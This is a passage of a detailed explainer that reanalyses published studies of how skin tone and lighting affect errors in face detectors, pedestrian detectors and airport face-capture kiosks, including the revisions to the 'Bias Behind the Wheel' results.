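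The 3% is invented, but it is compatible with the error rate Dooley and colleagues reported for the original images, which was far below 1% and was not broken down by skin type or lighting. The 129 faces the detector misses in the example are only 0.6% of the Casual Conversations images. Far fewer misses would cancel the narrowing. If each detector had missed 13 of the 4,291 dim images of people with darker skin, and no others, the gap in dim light would have been 0.6 points, the same as in bright light.

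The detectors may still have found nearly everyone in the original images, in which case the measured narrowing is about right. This would be easy to check. Most of the videos show exactly one person, so someone could count the original frames in which each detector found no face and sort them by skin type and lighting.

Dooley and colleagues compared each detector with itself because they wanted to know how much corruption changes its output, and this comparison isolates that effect. It can't measure how often a detector fails on people in dim light.

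### How certain the narrowing is

The narrowing is less certain than the regression makes it look, even as a result about corruption. The regression treats 4.8 million results as independent, but they come from 21,444 images that each appear 225 times (75 corruptions for each of three detectors). An image that is hard to read under one kind of blur is probably hard to read under another. If results for the same image had a correlation of only 0.1, the true uncertainty would be almost five times the regression's estimate. The gap in bright light would still be statistically clear, but the change between bright and dim light would not.

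Age also distorts the comparison. The detectors made more errors on older people, and the darker-skinned people in the dim images were unusually young. About 71% of those images show people aged 19 to 45, compared with 57% of the dim images of lighter-skinned people. In bright images, the shares are 45% and 42%. A rough calculation from the published error odds by age suggests that this imbalance accounts for about half of the narrowing.

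The gaps between other groups also shrank in dim light. The odds ratio between people aged 45 to 64 and those aged 19 to 45 fell from 1.15 to 1.08, and the ratio between men and women fell from 1.13 to 1.06. So the narrowing may have little to do with how much light skin reflects. Perhaps poor lighting causes so many of the errors in dim images that other differences between people matter less.

Dooley and colleagues grouped skin type IV with types V and VI as darker skin, which may have made the gap between lighter and darker skin look smaller in both kinds of lighting. In the gender test by Hazirbas and colleagues, precision dropped sharply between types IV and V, so the problem may mainly affect types V and VI.

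### The 2022 version

Counting faces can also miss errors that cancel out. If corruption makes a detector lose a person's face but find a "face" in the curtains, the total stays at one and the test records no error. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* by comparing where the detector drew its boxes. They also added three academic detectors, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face.

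The new measure was average precision, which depends on how well two boxes overlap. The overlap is the area the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a detector draws a box of 100 by 100 pixels on the original image and the same box 10 pixels to the right on the corrupted copy. The boxes share 9,000 pixels and cover 11,000, so the overlap is 0.82. The test compares this overlap with ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The box passes the seven thresholds up to 0.80 and fails the other three, so an image with one face scores 0.7.

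This measure is stricter than counting faces, but it penalises small shifts in the boxes that would hardly matter to a user. It still treats the boxes on the original image as correct, so faces the detector missed there don't count as errors.

All six detectors did significantly worse on darker skin overall, and all except YOLO5Face were more affected by corruption in dim images. In dim images, Dooley and colleagues found no significant difference between skin types for Amazon (p = 0.57), Microsoft (p = 0.08) or MogFace (p = 0.32), but the difference remained significant for Google, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. The tests don't show which skin group did worse in these three cases, or by how much. The paper states that the difference between skin types "decreases to zero in dimly lit environments", but the tests support this for only half of the detectors.

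### Repeating the test on newer detectors

These results describe the commercial services as they were in mid-2021. Microsoft's detector, for example, was a model released that February. The companies may have changed their detectors since then, so the error rates and the narrowing may not apply to current products.

Meta has since released a larger dataset. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes it but doesn't test any models on it. The dataset contains 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in seven countries, and its annotators labelled skin tone on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. This makes it better suited to comparing skin tones outside the United States. But its labels no longer include low ambient light. The closest substitutes are whether the person was indoors or outdoors and whether the weather was sunny, cloudy, rainy or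 dark. Neither measures the light on a face well, since most of the videos were filmed indoors, where a lamp can matter more than the weather. To repeat the comparison on this dataset, researchers would first have to label the lighting themselves.

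## Pedestrian detectors by day and by night

A pedestrian detector draws boxes around the people in pictures from a car's camera. Researchers can test one on street images in which annotators have boxed the pedestrians, and count the people it misses, which wasn't possible in the comparison of commercial face detectors. Two teams have used such images to compare skin tones by day and by night. In the first version of the better-known paper, from August 2023, eight detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians more often than lighter-skinned ones, and the gap was wider at night. In the revised version, the average gap almost disappeared. At night, the detectors now missed lighter-skinned pedestrians more often, though that result is based on only 119 darker-skinned people.

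### The first test, in 2019

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) used BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 images from drives in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, labelled by time of day but not by skin tone. When the team tried to add skin tone labels, even the same annotator often labelled the same person differently on different occasions, mainly because many of the people were tiny in the images. The team therefore kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels (for example, 70 pixels wide and 143 tall).

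That left 487 people in the validation images, which developers hold back from training. The researchers labelled these themselves, 387 as lighter-skinned (Fitzpatrick types I to III) and 100 as darker-skinned (types IV to VI). Three online workers judged the skin tone of each of 4,979 people in the training images, and the researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed. This gave 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people.

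Wilson and colleagues then ran eight detectors on the validation images and measured their average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the people and falls when it draws boxes where there is nobody. A person counts as found only if the overlap between the detector's box and the annotator's box, measured as in the 2022 test of face detectors, reaches a set threshold. With an overlap of 0.6, for example, the person counts as found at a threshold of 0.5 but as missed at 0.75.

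| Average precision, eight detectors | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of at least 0.5 | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.6 points |
| Overlap of at least 0.75 | 67.1% | 55.9% | 11.2 points |

The detectors therefore found the two groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box is less serious than missing someone, but it could give a car the wrong position for that person.

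The researchers checked whether darker-skinned people simply appeared in harder scenes. Leaving out people who were partly hidden behind something (occluded) didn't remove the gap at the stricter threshold, which grew from 11.2 to 12.5 points. They then split the images by time of day, using one detector that they had trained on BDD100K:

| Average precision | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
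| Day (297 and 75 people), overlap 0.5 | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| Day, overlap 0.75 | 63.9% | 58.4% |
| Night (69 and 15 people), overlap 0.5 | 81.4% | 91.7% |
| Night, overlap 0.75 | 41.7% | 53.2% |

At night, the detector did better on darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that time of day explained the overall gap. That conclusion is reasonable, because the gap was present by day, when most of the people appeared. But 15 people are too few to show whether darkness widens or narrows the gap, since missing one more of them would lower the share detected by almost 7 points.

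The overall gap is uncertain too. Wilson and colleagues write in the main text that it "persists" on the larger set of training images, but in the appendix that it "did not seem to persist" there. Across those 3,513 people, the eight detectors scored 62.0% for lighter skin and 62.2% for darker skin at the stricter threshold. A gap of 3.5 points appeared only after the researchers left out occluded people, compared with 12.5 points in the validation images. At the looser threshold, all eight detectors did better on darker-skinned people, by an average of 2.5 points. The researchers estimated that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

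They also tried to reduce the gap by making errors on darker-skinned people count for more during training. Doubling the weight of these errors reduced the gap at the stricter threshold from 6.3 to 5.1 points, and higher weights did no better. Georgia Tech, where the three researchers worked, reported that they had been able to "correct for the inequity", which overstates this result.

The study led to headlines about self-driving cars endangering people of colour. In *Racist Self-Driving Cars Concerns Are (Well-Intentioned) Clickbait*, The Drive dismissed these headlines as designed to generate traffic. According to Georgia Tech, much of the criticism was that the team had not tested the models car companies use, which are not public. Hoffman later co-wrote *ICON²* (2023), which presents a method for separating such gaps from differences in scene difficulty, but applies it to neighbourhood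 income instead of skin tone.

### The 2023 result and its headlines

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets and compared miss rates by gender and age as well as skin tone. Four of the detectors were general ones that also detect cars and traffic lights (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN). The other four were built only for pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). The miss rate was the share of people for whom a detector drew no box with an overlap above 0.5.

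The skin-tone comparison used only BDD100K, because the other three datasets come from European cities and show few people with dark skin. The comparison had 3,513 labels, 2,724 for lighter skin and 789 for darker skin. These counts match those of the 2019 training images, so the new study tested more detectors without adding people.

The first version, dated 5 August 2023, reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people, by an average of 7.52 percentage points. The gap was 7.14 points by day and 9.86 at night. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* attributed much of the gap to training images that show more people with light skin than dark. Outlets including IoT World Today covered the findings, in its case in *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children*.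 The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023) classed the matter as an "AI Incident" but acknowledged that the software tested was not exactly what companies use.

The figures 7.14% and 9.86%, which some press reports gave as the error rates for dark-skinned pedestrians, are each the difference between two error rates. The actual miss rates were much higher. In the first version's dry-weather images, the eight detectors missed an average of 33.4% of darker-skinned people and 26.1% of lighter-skinned people.

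### What changed between the versions

Li and colleagues posted a third version of the paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, with revised results in April 2024. The table shows the average gaps before and after the revision. A positive number means the detectors missed darker-skinned people more often.

| Images | First version | Revised versions |
|---|---|---|
| All | +7.52 points | −0.44 points |
| Day | +7.14 | −0.15 |
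| Night | +9.86 | −3.16 |
| Dry weather | +7.36 | +0.40 |
| Rain | +10.87 | −0.73 |

The change is much easier to understand detector by detector. The figures below are for dry weather.

| Detector | Lighter skin, first version | Darker skin, first version | Lighter skin, revised | Darker skin, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
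| Faster R-CNN | 4.7% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.0% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| ALFNet | 34.7% | 37.0% | 34.9% | 36.9% |
| CSP | 52.9% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 57.0% |
| MGAN | 44.5% | 47.9% | 44.7% | 47.8% |
| PRNet | 51.6% | 53.0% | 52.0% | 52.9% |

Almost all of the gap in the first version came from YOLOX and RetinaNet. Across the other six detectors, the average gap in dry weather was 1.2 points. In the revised table, the miss rates of YOLOX and RetinaNet for darker skin were about 30 points lower, while the other figures barely changed.

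Converting the percentages to counts shows that YOLOX missed 194 of 576 darker-skinned people in the first version and 20 of 577 in the revised version. Each of the four pedestrian-only detectors missed the same number in both versions (213, 329, 276 and 305). New skin-tone labels or new images are therefore unlikely to explain the change, since they would have altered the results of all eight detectors.

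The detectors themselves may have changed. The revised paper lists larger backbones (the part of the network that extracts features from the image) for RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, and none for YOLOX. A better backbone could reduce errors, but to account for the new results it would have had to detect about 90% of the darker-skinned people YOLOX had missed and only 36% of the lighter-skinned people it had missed. For RetinaNet, it would have had to detect 89% and 25%. An error in how the first version scored darker-skinned people for these two detectors seems more likely, though the tables can't show what the error was.

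The 2019 study supports the revised figures. Its appendix appears to cover the same 3,513 people and uses the same overlap threshold. All of its detectors did slightly better on darker-skinned people, so a detector that missed a third of them but only 7% of lighter-skinned people would have been a striking exception.

The same two detectors probably also produced the widening at night. If the other six had the same gaps by day and at night in both versions, YOLOX and RetinaNet would need gaps of about 26 points by day and 46 at night to produce the first version's averages. The daytime figure is close to their actual average gap in dry weather, 25.8 points. The first version had a similar pattern in rain, where the average gap grew from 25.8 to 39.1 points for these two detectors but only from 1.2 to 1.5 for the other six.

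The revised results also undermine the first version's explanations. Li and colleagues had pointed to the design of YOLOX and RetinaNet, which find and classify objects in a single step. In the revised results, RetinaNet has the largest gap of the four general detectors, but it detects darker-skinned people better. Li and colleagues had also concluded that low brightness and low contrast made detection worse especially for darker-skinned people. The revised paper no longer sorts images into five levels of brightness, and its results for contrast are mixed. As contrast falls, CSP and PRNet have more trouble with darker-skinned people, while RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN have more trouble with lighter-skinned people.

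The published version of *Bias behind the Wheel* (2025) states that performance by gender and skin tone "does not exhibit a large difference". Its abstract, as presented at a software engineering conference that June, gives no result for skin tone. The abstract reports that detectors miss children 20.14 percentage points more often than adults and show "significant gender biases during night time". The detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men at night, compared with 17.3% and 17.2% by day.

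### Day and night in the revised results

The average gap between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people was only 0.44 points because two opposite patterns partly offset each other. The general detectors missed an average of 6.2% of lighter-skinned people and 3.6% of darker-skinned people. The difference was statistically significant for three of them, at 2.17 points for Cascade R-CNN, 2.62 for Faster R-CNN and 3.90 for RetinaNet. The pedestrian-only detectors missed 54.1% of lighter-skinned people and 55.8% of darker-skinned people.

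| Detector | Lighter skin, day | Darker skin, day | Lighter skin, night | Darker skin, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 4.9% | 4.0% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| RetinaNet | 7.4% | 4.3% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.4% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.8% | 3.0% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| ALFNet | 37.1% | 38.7% | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| CSP | 55.9% | 59.9% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| MGAN | 47.1% | 49.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
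| PRNet | 54.4% | 54.6% | 89.3% | 86.6% |

From day to night, the gap shifted in favour of darker-skinned people for all eight detectors, by between 1.1 and 5.2 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because all eight were tested on the same people. If a few lighter-skinned people happened to be standing in deep shadow, most of the detectors would probably miss them.

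Judging from the night-time percentages, the images show only 411 lighter-skinned and 119 darker-skinned people. YOLOX missed three of the 119, Cascade R-CNN four, Faster R-CNN five and RetinaNet six. For Faster R-CNN, the gap moved 2.6 points in favour of darker-skinned people, with a margin of error of about 4.8 points. The true change could therefore be anywhere from about 7 points in their favour to 2 points against them. The range is similar for the other three general detectors, so the gap is unlikely to widen much against darker-skinned people for these four detectors on images like these.

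The results for the pedestrian-only detectors are much less certain. ALFNet's gap changed by 1.1 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so night could have widened it by almost 9 points against darker-skinned people without the test detecting it. CSP's gap shrank from 4 points to almost nothing, mainly because it missed 92% of both groups at night, which left little room for a difference.

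### Why lighter-skinned people might fare worse at night

In both the 2019 and 2023 studies, general detectors did worse on lighter-skinned people at night. This is the opposite of the result expected from physics alone, since darker skin reflects less light. The 2019 result came from the validation images and the 2023 result apparently came from the training images, so the two results are based on different people.

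Occlusion may be part of the reason. In the 2019 training images, 32% of lighter-skinned people were partly hidden, compared with 28% of darker-skinned people. When Wilson and colleagues excluded partly hidden people, the advantage for darker-skinned people at the looser threshold fell from 2.5 points to 0.5. The revised results seem to include them, since the label counts match the full set. If so, much of the overall difference for the general detectors may have little to do with skin tone. But neither study reports occlusion separately for day and night, so it is unclear how much of the night-time difference occlusion explains.

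The labelling may matter even more, because the workers had to see people's skin tone to label it. Of the 4,979 people they looked at, 1,466 got no skin-tone label. Darker-skinned people in dark streets are probably among the hardest to judge. Suppose 100 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people are on the same street at night, half of each group under lamps and half in shadow. If the workers can label everyone under the lamps but only the lighter-skinned people in shadow, the test compares 100 lighter-skinned people in mixed light with 50 darker-skinned people in good light. A detector that misses 2% of people under the lamps and 20% of people in shadow would then miss 11% of the labelled lighter-skinned people and 2% of the labelled darker-skinned people, even though skin tone has no effect on its accuracy. Tests with simulated pedestrians avoid this problem because the pedestrians'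 skin tone is known in advance.

The size limit also excludes the people for whom dim light should matter most. A person whose box covers 10,000 pixels is usually fairly close, where headlamps may reach them. A distant pedestrian gives the detector far fewer pixels to work with, and may be the one a fast car needs to detect. Night is also a crude label, since it covers both a bright shopping street and an unlit road, and neither study measured the light on the person.

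Neither study tested lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light, or thermal cameras, which record heat. Both can work without street lighting, so a car that combines them with an ordinary camera could have a different gap at night.

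## Darkened photographs compared with photographs taken in dim light

Street images don't show the same pedestrian in the same spot by day and by night, so researchers can instead darken a photograph on a computer or put a simulated pedestrian in a virtual street. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested one person detector with both methods and on photographs taken in dim light. The detector was still better at detecting lighter-skinned people in the artificially darkened photographs, but it did about equally well on lighter- and darker-skinned people in the real dim photographs. Much of this difference probably comes from the methods, because a photograph darkened on a computer has far less noise than one taken in dim light.

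### FACET's labels and results

The photographs came from *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a test set made by Meta. Its 31,702 images show 49,551 people in 52 roles such as farmer, guitarist and nurse. Annotators drew a box around each of these people and labelled their skin tone, lighting, hair and other features.

Three annotators judged each person on the Monk scale, and each was asked to pick at least two neighbouring tones. FACET includes all their choices, so one person can count under several tones. Tones in the middle of the scale are the most common. Tone 4 applies to 54% of the people, tone 1 to 10% and tone 10 to 3%. For 37% of the people, the labels include "cannot be determined".

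The lighting label describes the light on the person, so it is more relevant than a day or night label for the whole scene. Annotators judged the lighting by eye from the finished picture and could choose two labels in borderline cases. They marked about 40,000 people as well lit, 11,000 as dimly lit, 1,000 as underexposed and 941 as overexposed.

Gustafson and colleagues tested two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, and measured recall, the share of people each one found. The table compares the two ends of the Monk scale.

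| Recall | Tone 1 (lightest) | Tone 10 (darkest) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, overlap 0.5 | 98.4% | 96.5% | 1.9 points |
| Faster R-CNN, overlap 0.75 | 85.0% | 80.4% | 4.6 points |
| DETR, overlap 0.5 | 99.0% | 98.2% | 0.8 points |
| DETR, overlap 0.75 | 93.3% | 90.1% | 3.2 points |

As in the 2019 pedestrian study, the gap is larger at the stricter threshold, so much of it comes from badly placed boxes.

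Gustafson and colleagues also compared tones 1 to 3 with tones 8 to 10 among people with the same type of hair. At the looser threshold, Faster R-CNN found darker-skinned people slightly more often for five of the six hair types. The exception was bald people, where it found 96.7% of those with darker skin and 99.0% of those with lighter skin. The overall gap at that threshold must therefore come mostly from bald people and from the 45% of people in the dataset whose hair type the annotators couldn't determine. Hair may be hard to judge because the person is wearing a hat or is far away, or because the picture is dark, and any of these could also make the person harder to detect.

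The paper doesn't break down either detector's results by lighting. Pathiraja and colleagues, at Arizona State University, did so for DETR.

### One detector, several tests

DETR proposes many boxes for each image and gives each a confidence score. Pathiraja and colleagues measured its recall, averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and its average confidence in correct boxes. They darkened photographs by multiplying the pixel values by a factor between 1 (the original) and 0 (black), in steps of 0.1.

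| Test | Result by skin tone |
|---|---|
| All photographs, darkened on a computer | Lightest tone best and darkest tone worst at every level |
| 1,000 images per tone, darkened on a computer | Lighter tones generally ahead on recall, no clear difference in confidence |
| Photographs labelled well lit | Lighter tones ahead |
| Photographs labelled dimly lit | About equal |
| Only images in which everyone shares a skin-tone label, darkened on a computer | Darker tones ahead, except on confidence in correct boxes |
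| Simulated streets with fog | Little difference |

Accuracy fell for every skin tone as the photographs got darker and stayed highest for the lightest tone. Darkening therefore didn't remove the gap, but it could have widened or narrowed it. The paper shows these results as graphs and doesn't state the size of the gap at each level of darkness.

### What darkening on a computer leaves out

Artificially darkening a photograph keeps the person, pose, distance, background and skin-tone label the same, so any fall in accuracy must come from the change in pixel values. But that change differs from a real loss of light in three ways.

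The most important difference is noise. In the earlier example, the lighter face's signal-to-noise ratio was 2.2 times the darker face's, and this rose to 3.3 times when the light fell to a twentieth. Dividing the original photograph's pixel values by 20 would shrink the signal and the noise equally, so the factor would stay at 2.2 apart from rounding. A test on darkened photographs therefore leaves out the main physical reason to expect a wider gap in dim light.

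Multiplying the pixel values also changes the brightness of the two faces in the wrong proportions. Because of gamma encoding, half the pixel value corresponds to roughly a quarter of the light. If the two faces have pixel values of 170 and 89, multiplying by 0.1 gives 17 and 9. A real 71-fold fall in light would also take the lighter face to 17, but it would take the darker face to about 5. The darker face is therefore almost twice as bright in the artificially darkened photograph as it should be.

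A camera adjusts its exposure and gain to the available light, so a photograph taken in a dim room may show faces at nearly normal brightness but with a lot of grain or blur. A photograph darkened afterwards shows faces that are clean but unusually dark. DETR learned from ordinary photographs, so the darkening test may mainly measure how well it handles unfamiliar pixel values.

Because of these differences, the test is more useful for studying underexposed pictures than for predicting what happens at night. It is also likely to understate any widening of the gap in error rates caused by noise.

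### What else changes in real dim photographs

FACET's dimly lit photographs include real noise and real exposure decisions, but they also show different people in different scenes, and the mix of roles varies with skin tone. Judging from Gustafson and colleagues' published counts, tone 10 applies to 4.5% of labourers but only 1.6% of law-enforcement officers, while tone 1 applies to 3.7% of labourers and 12.2% of officers. A labourer bending over a crop is probably harder to detect than an officer standing in a street, whatever their skin tone.

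The same problem could hide a gap between skin tones in dim light. A singer on a dark stage may be close to the camera and under a spotlight, while a worker in a dim workshop may be half hidden behind a machine. If the dim photographs of darker-skinned people included more singers, and those of lighter-skinned people more workers, the two groups could have equal recall even if darker skin made detection harder. Neither paper breaks down roles by both skin tone and lighting, so it isn't clear whether this happened.

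The dataset also has few people at the dark end of the scale, with between 1,200 and 1,500 at tone 10. If 22% of them were dimly lit, as in the whole dataset, the comparison would include about 300. With a recall of about 90% at the stricter threshold, the margin of error for those 300 would be about 3.4 points, slightly more than DETR's entire gap between tones 1 and 10. "About equal" could therefore be compatible with a gap as large as the overall one.

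The skin tone labels also add some uncertainty, because dim light can make skin look darker. Some people with medium skin may have been labeled as having darker skin in the dim photographs, which would make the groups more alike and the gap smaller.

### Why the advantage reversed in single-tone images

Pathiraja and colleagues also wanted to measure precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, for each skin tone. If an image shows people with different skin tones, a false box around a lamp post can't be assigned to any one tone, so they kept only images in which all the labelled people shared a tone. For darker tones, the detector now had higher recall and precision and was less confident in its false boxes. For lighter tones, it did better only in being more confident in its correct boxes.

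Pathiraja and colleagues suggest that the detector may divide its boxes and confidence unevenly between skin tones in mixed groups. A simpler explanation is that removing some images changed the sample. DETR processes each image separately, so removing some doesn't affect which people it detects in the rest.

Suppose the detector finds 90% of lighter-skinned people and 91% of darker-skinned people in the images that remain, and 80% of both groups in the images that were removed. If the removed images contain 20% of the lighter-skinned people and 50% of the darker-skinned people, overall recall is 88% for lighter skin and 85.5% for darker skin. Overall recall is lower for darker skin even though the detector does at least as well on darker-skinned people in each set.

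The filter probably affected the groups unequally, because the darkest tones are rare. If people appeared together at random, a person with tone 10 would have a companion of the same tone only 3% of the time, compared with 10% for tone 1. The filter would then remove more of tone 10's group photographs and leave mostly pictures of one person, which are usually easier. People don't choose their companions at random, so the real imbalance may be smaller.

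The precision results are also hard to interpret, because FACET has boxes only for people in its 52 roles, and a detector that correctly finds a bystander is marked wrong. In a picture of a guitarist and 20 spectators, a perfect detector could be scored as having one correct box and 20 false ones. Precision on FACET therefore depends partly on how crowded the background is, and the higher precision for darker skin may be weak evidence of how often the detector reports people who aren't there.

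### Simulated pedestrians

Pathiraja and colleagues also used CARLA, a driving simulator, to send a virtual car through a town and save an image every five seconds. Each run used one type of pedestrian and one level of fog, and produced about 1,000 images.

Skin tone and gender had little effect, but DETR was consistently worse at finding children. The largest recall gap between pedestrians of different body sizes fell from 9.45 points in clear air to 4.95 in the thickest fog, and the largest gap between genders fell from 4.71 to 2.27. Fog made detection harder, so these gaps may have narrowed because the detector also began to miss people it had found easily in clear air.

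The skin-tone result is weak evidence about dim light because the published runs varied fog, not darkness. Fog scatters light and reduces contrast across the scene, whereas in darkness fewer photons reach the sensor. The simulator's clouds could not be used to simulate dim light either, because they made the sky darker but the ambient light brighter.

Each skin tone also had only one pedestrian model. A thousand images of one model show it from many angles and distances, but a result could still be due to its hair, build or clothes rather than its skin tone. Pathiraja and colleagues chose models in similar clothing to limit this problem. But nearly all of CARLA's pedestrians have only their face and hands showing, so skin tone changes few of the pixels.

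That may also be true of many real pedestrians. The researchers looked at maps of the image regions DETR weighted most, and these regions seemed to cover the whole person, not only the exposed skin. If so, skin tone should matter less to DETR than to a face detector, though the researchers judged the maps by eye and call this speculation.

### Sony's FHIBE

A newer dataset, FHIBE, has better information for separating skin tone from lighting. Its labels include six lighting conditions and the six Fitzpatrick skin types. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sony AI collected the 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, who consented to this use and were paid. The photographs come from 81 countries and areas and 785 camera models.

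According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), participants reported their natural skin tone, as well as their apparent skin tone and the lighting in each photograph. Researchers can group people by natural tone, which stays the same when the light changes. The companion *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists both skin tone and illumination as subjective labels.

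The camera settings provide a check on the lighting labels. The dataset records aperture, shutter speed and ISO, and for a correctly exposed picture the brightness of the scene is roughly proportional to

(aperture number)² / (exposure time × ISO).

At the same aperture, a photograph taken at 1/30 of a second and ISO 1600 implies about 530 times less light than one taken at 1/1000 of a second and ISO 100. This estimate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as dim, but it describes the scene as a whole, and a face in front of a bright window could be much darker.

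Xiang and colleagues ran four person detectors, including Faster R-CNN and DETR, on both FHIBE and FACET. The detectors were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but for lighter skin on FACET. They traced differences in accuracy to factors such as pose, hugging, the shape of the image and how much of the body was visible. On the FHIBE images in which most of the body was visible, Faster R-CNN's accuracy did not differ significantly between skin tones. This smaller sample also makes a difference harder to detect, but the result fits the evidence from hair types in FACET. In both datasets, an apparent effect of skin tone may partly reflect how clearly the person could be seen.

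Face detection had no simple pattern by skin tone either. Xiang and colleagues compared groups defined by pronouns, skin type and ancestry. The RetinaFace detector did worst on men with type II skin and African ancestry, while the MTCNN detector did best on women with the same skin type and ancestry. Across all the tasks, though, people with darker skin were more often in the groups with the worst results.

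The team also tested BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images. When they asked it what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people with darker skin. This bias affects how the model describes people who are visible in the image, so better lighting wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

The article doesn't report accuracy by lighting or list lighting among its explanations for the person-detection results. Other researchers could use the labels to make this comparison, but FHIBE would probably understate the problem in very dim light. Sony required every photograph to be clear enough for annotators to mark facial landmarks, and rejected excessively blurry ones. These rules exclude many of the pictures in which a detector is most likely to miss someone.

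## Face-capture kiosks tested on volunteers with measured skin

In a scenario test, volunteers use a complete system, with its own camera, software and signs, in a laboratory arranged like an airport or border crossing. The results include people the camera failed to photograph, who are missing from a dataset of finished photographs. The Maryland Test Facility runs scenario tests for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

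*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two face-capture kiosks. One kiosk failed on far more people than the other, especially people with darker skin, and the likely cause was an old, free face detector. The same detector almost never failed on carefully taken photographs of the same people. The gap between skin tones therefore depended on how the picture was taken, but the study can't show how much of that was due to light.

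### Two kiosks and the same 624 people

Both kiosks were already in limited use, and their wider deployment depended on the test. Each of the 624 volunteers stood on a floor marker in front of kiosk A and then did the same at kiosk B (the study withholds the product names). Each kiosk tried to take one picture of the person's face and then ran its own quality check. Getting no picture, or one that didn't pass the check, counted as a failure to acquire.

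Kiosk A failed to acquire 2 people (0.32%) and kiosk B failed to acquire 44 (7.05%). Kiosk A had just acquired 43 of those 44, so kiosk B's poor result wasn't due to an unusually difficult group of volunteers.

The researchers measured each person's skin lightness (L*) that day at both temples with a calibrated colour meter, so the values didn't depend on either kiosk's camera. Volunteers reported their own race, age, sex and height, and two reviewers noted who wore glasses or a head covering. The table compares kiosk B's failure rates across groups.

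| Groups compared | Higher failure rate | Lower failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lightness, L* 21.1 to 33.4 and 53.7 to 55.2 | 17.74% (darker) | 0% (lighter) |
| Race, Black and white | 9.40% (Black) | 4.02% (white) |
| Glasses | 15.38% (worn) | 3.26% (not worn) |
| Head covering | 24.05% (worn) | 4.59% (not worn) |
| Sex | 9.59% (men) | 4.82% (women) |
| Age, 61 and over and 31 to 45 | 11.31% (older) | 4.40% (younger) |

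Some of these groups are small, and the 17.74% failure rate for the darkest skin appears to be 11 people out of 62. The paper's counts of people with and without glasses and head coverings seem to be swapped, because these rates give 44 failures only if 195 people wore glasses and 79 had their heads covered.

### What the logistic model estimates

The groups in the table overlap. Older people wear glasses more often, for example, so part of the difference by age may really come from glasses. Cook and colleagues separated the factors with logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each one while holding the others constant. If p is the probability of a failure, the model has the form

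ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of failure. Each x is a characteristic of the person, and its β is how much that characteristic raises or lowers the log odds.

The researchers started with seven characteristics: race, age, sex, height, skin lightness, glasses and head covering. They then searched for the version with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, k ln(n) − 2 ln(L), where k is the number of coefficients, n the number of people and L how probable the model makes the observed results. The first term penalises complexity, so a characteristic stays only if it improves the fit enough to pay for itself. For kiosk B, four remained:

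log odds = −4.23 − 0.63 × lightness + 1.90 × head covering + 1.92 × glasses + 0.52 × age

Lightness and age are measured in standard deviations from the average. Glasses and head covering are each 1 if the person wears them and 0 if not. For someone of average lightness and age who wears neither, the log odds are −4.23, which is a probability of 1.4%.

Each standard deviation towards darker skin multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.63, or about 1.9. The darkest volunteer was 2.87 standard deviations below the average lightness, which gives log odds of −4.23 + 0.63 × 2.87 = −2.42, or a failure probability of about 8%. The lightest was 1.89 above average, which gives log odds of −5.42, or about 0.4%. The published predictions, which use unrounded coefficients, are 8.03% and 0.45%.

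The 8.03% is lower than the 17.74% in the table because it describes a person of average age without glasses or a head covering, while some people in the real group wore glasses or head coverings. It is also imprecise, since the published standard error of 4 points implies a range of roughly 3% to 20%.

The researchers left out interaction terms because there were too few failures to fit a more complex model reliably. Their model therefore multiplies the odds of failure for darker skin by the same factor whether or not someone wears glasses. For people with glasses, it predicts failure rates of about 3% at the lightest skin and 37% at the darkest, a gap of about 34 points, compared with 7.6 points for people without glasses. The wider gap results from using the same factor for both groups, and the study didn't test whether glasses affect people with darker skin more.

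### Three detectors on two sets of pictures

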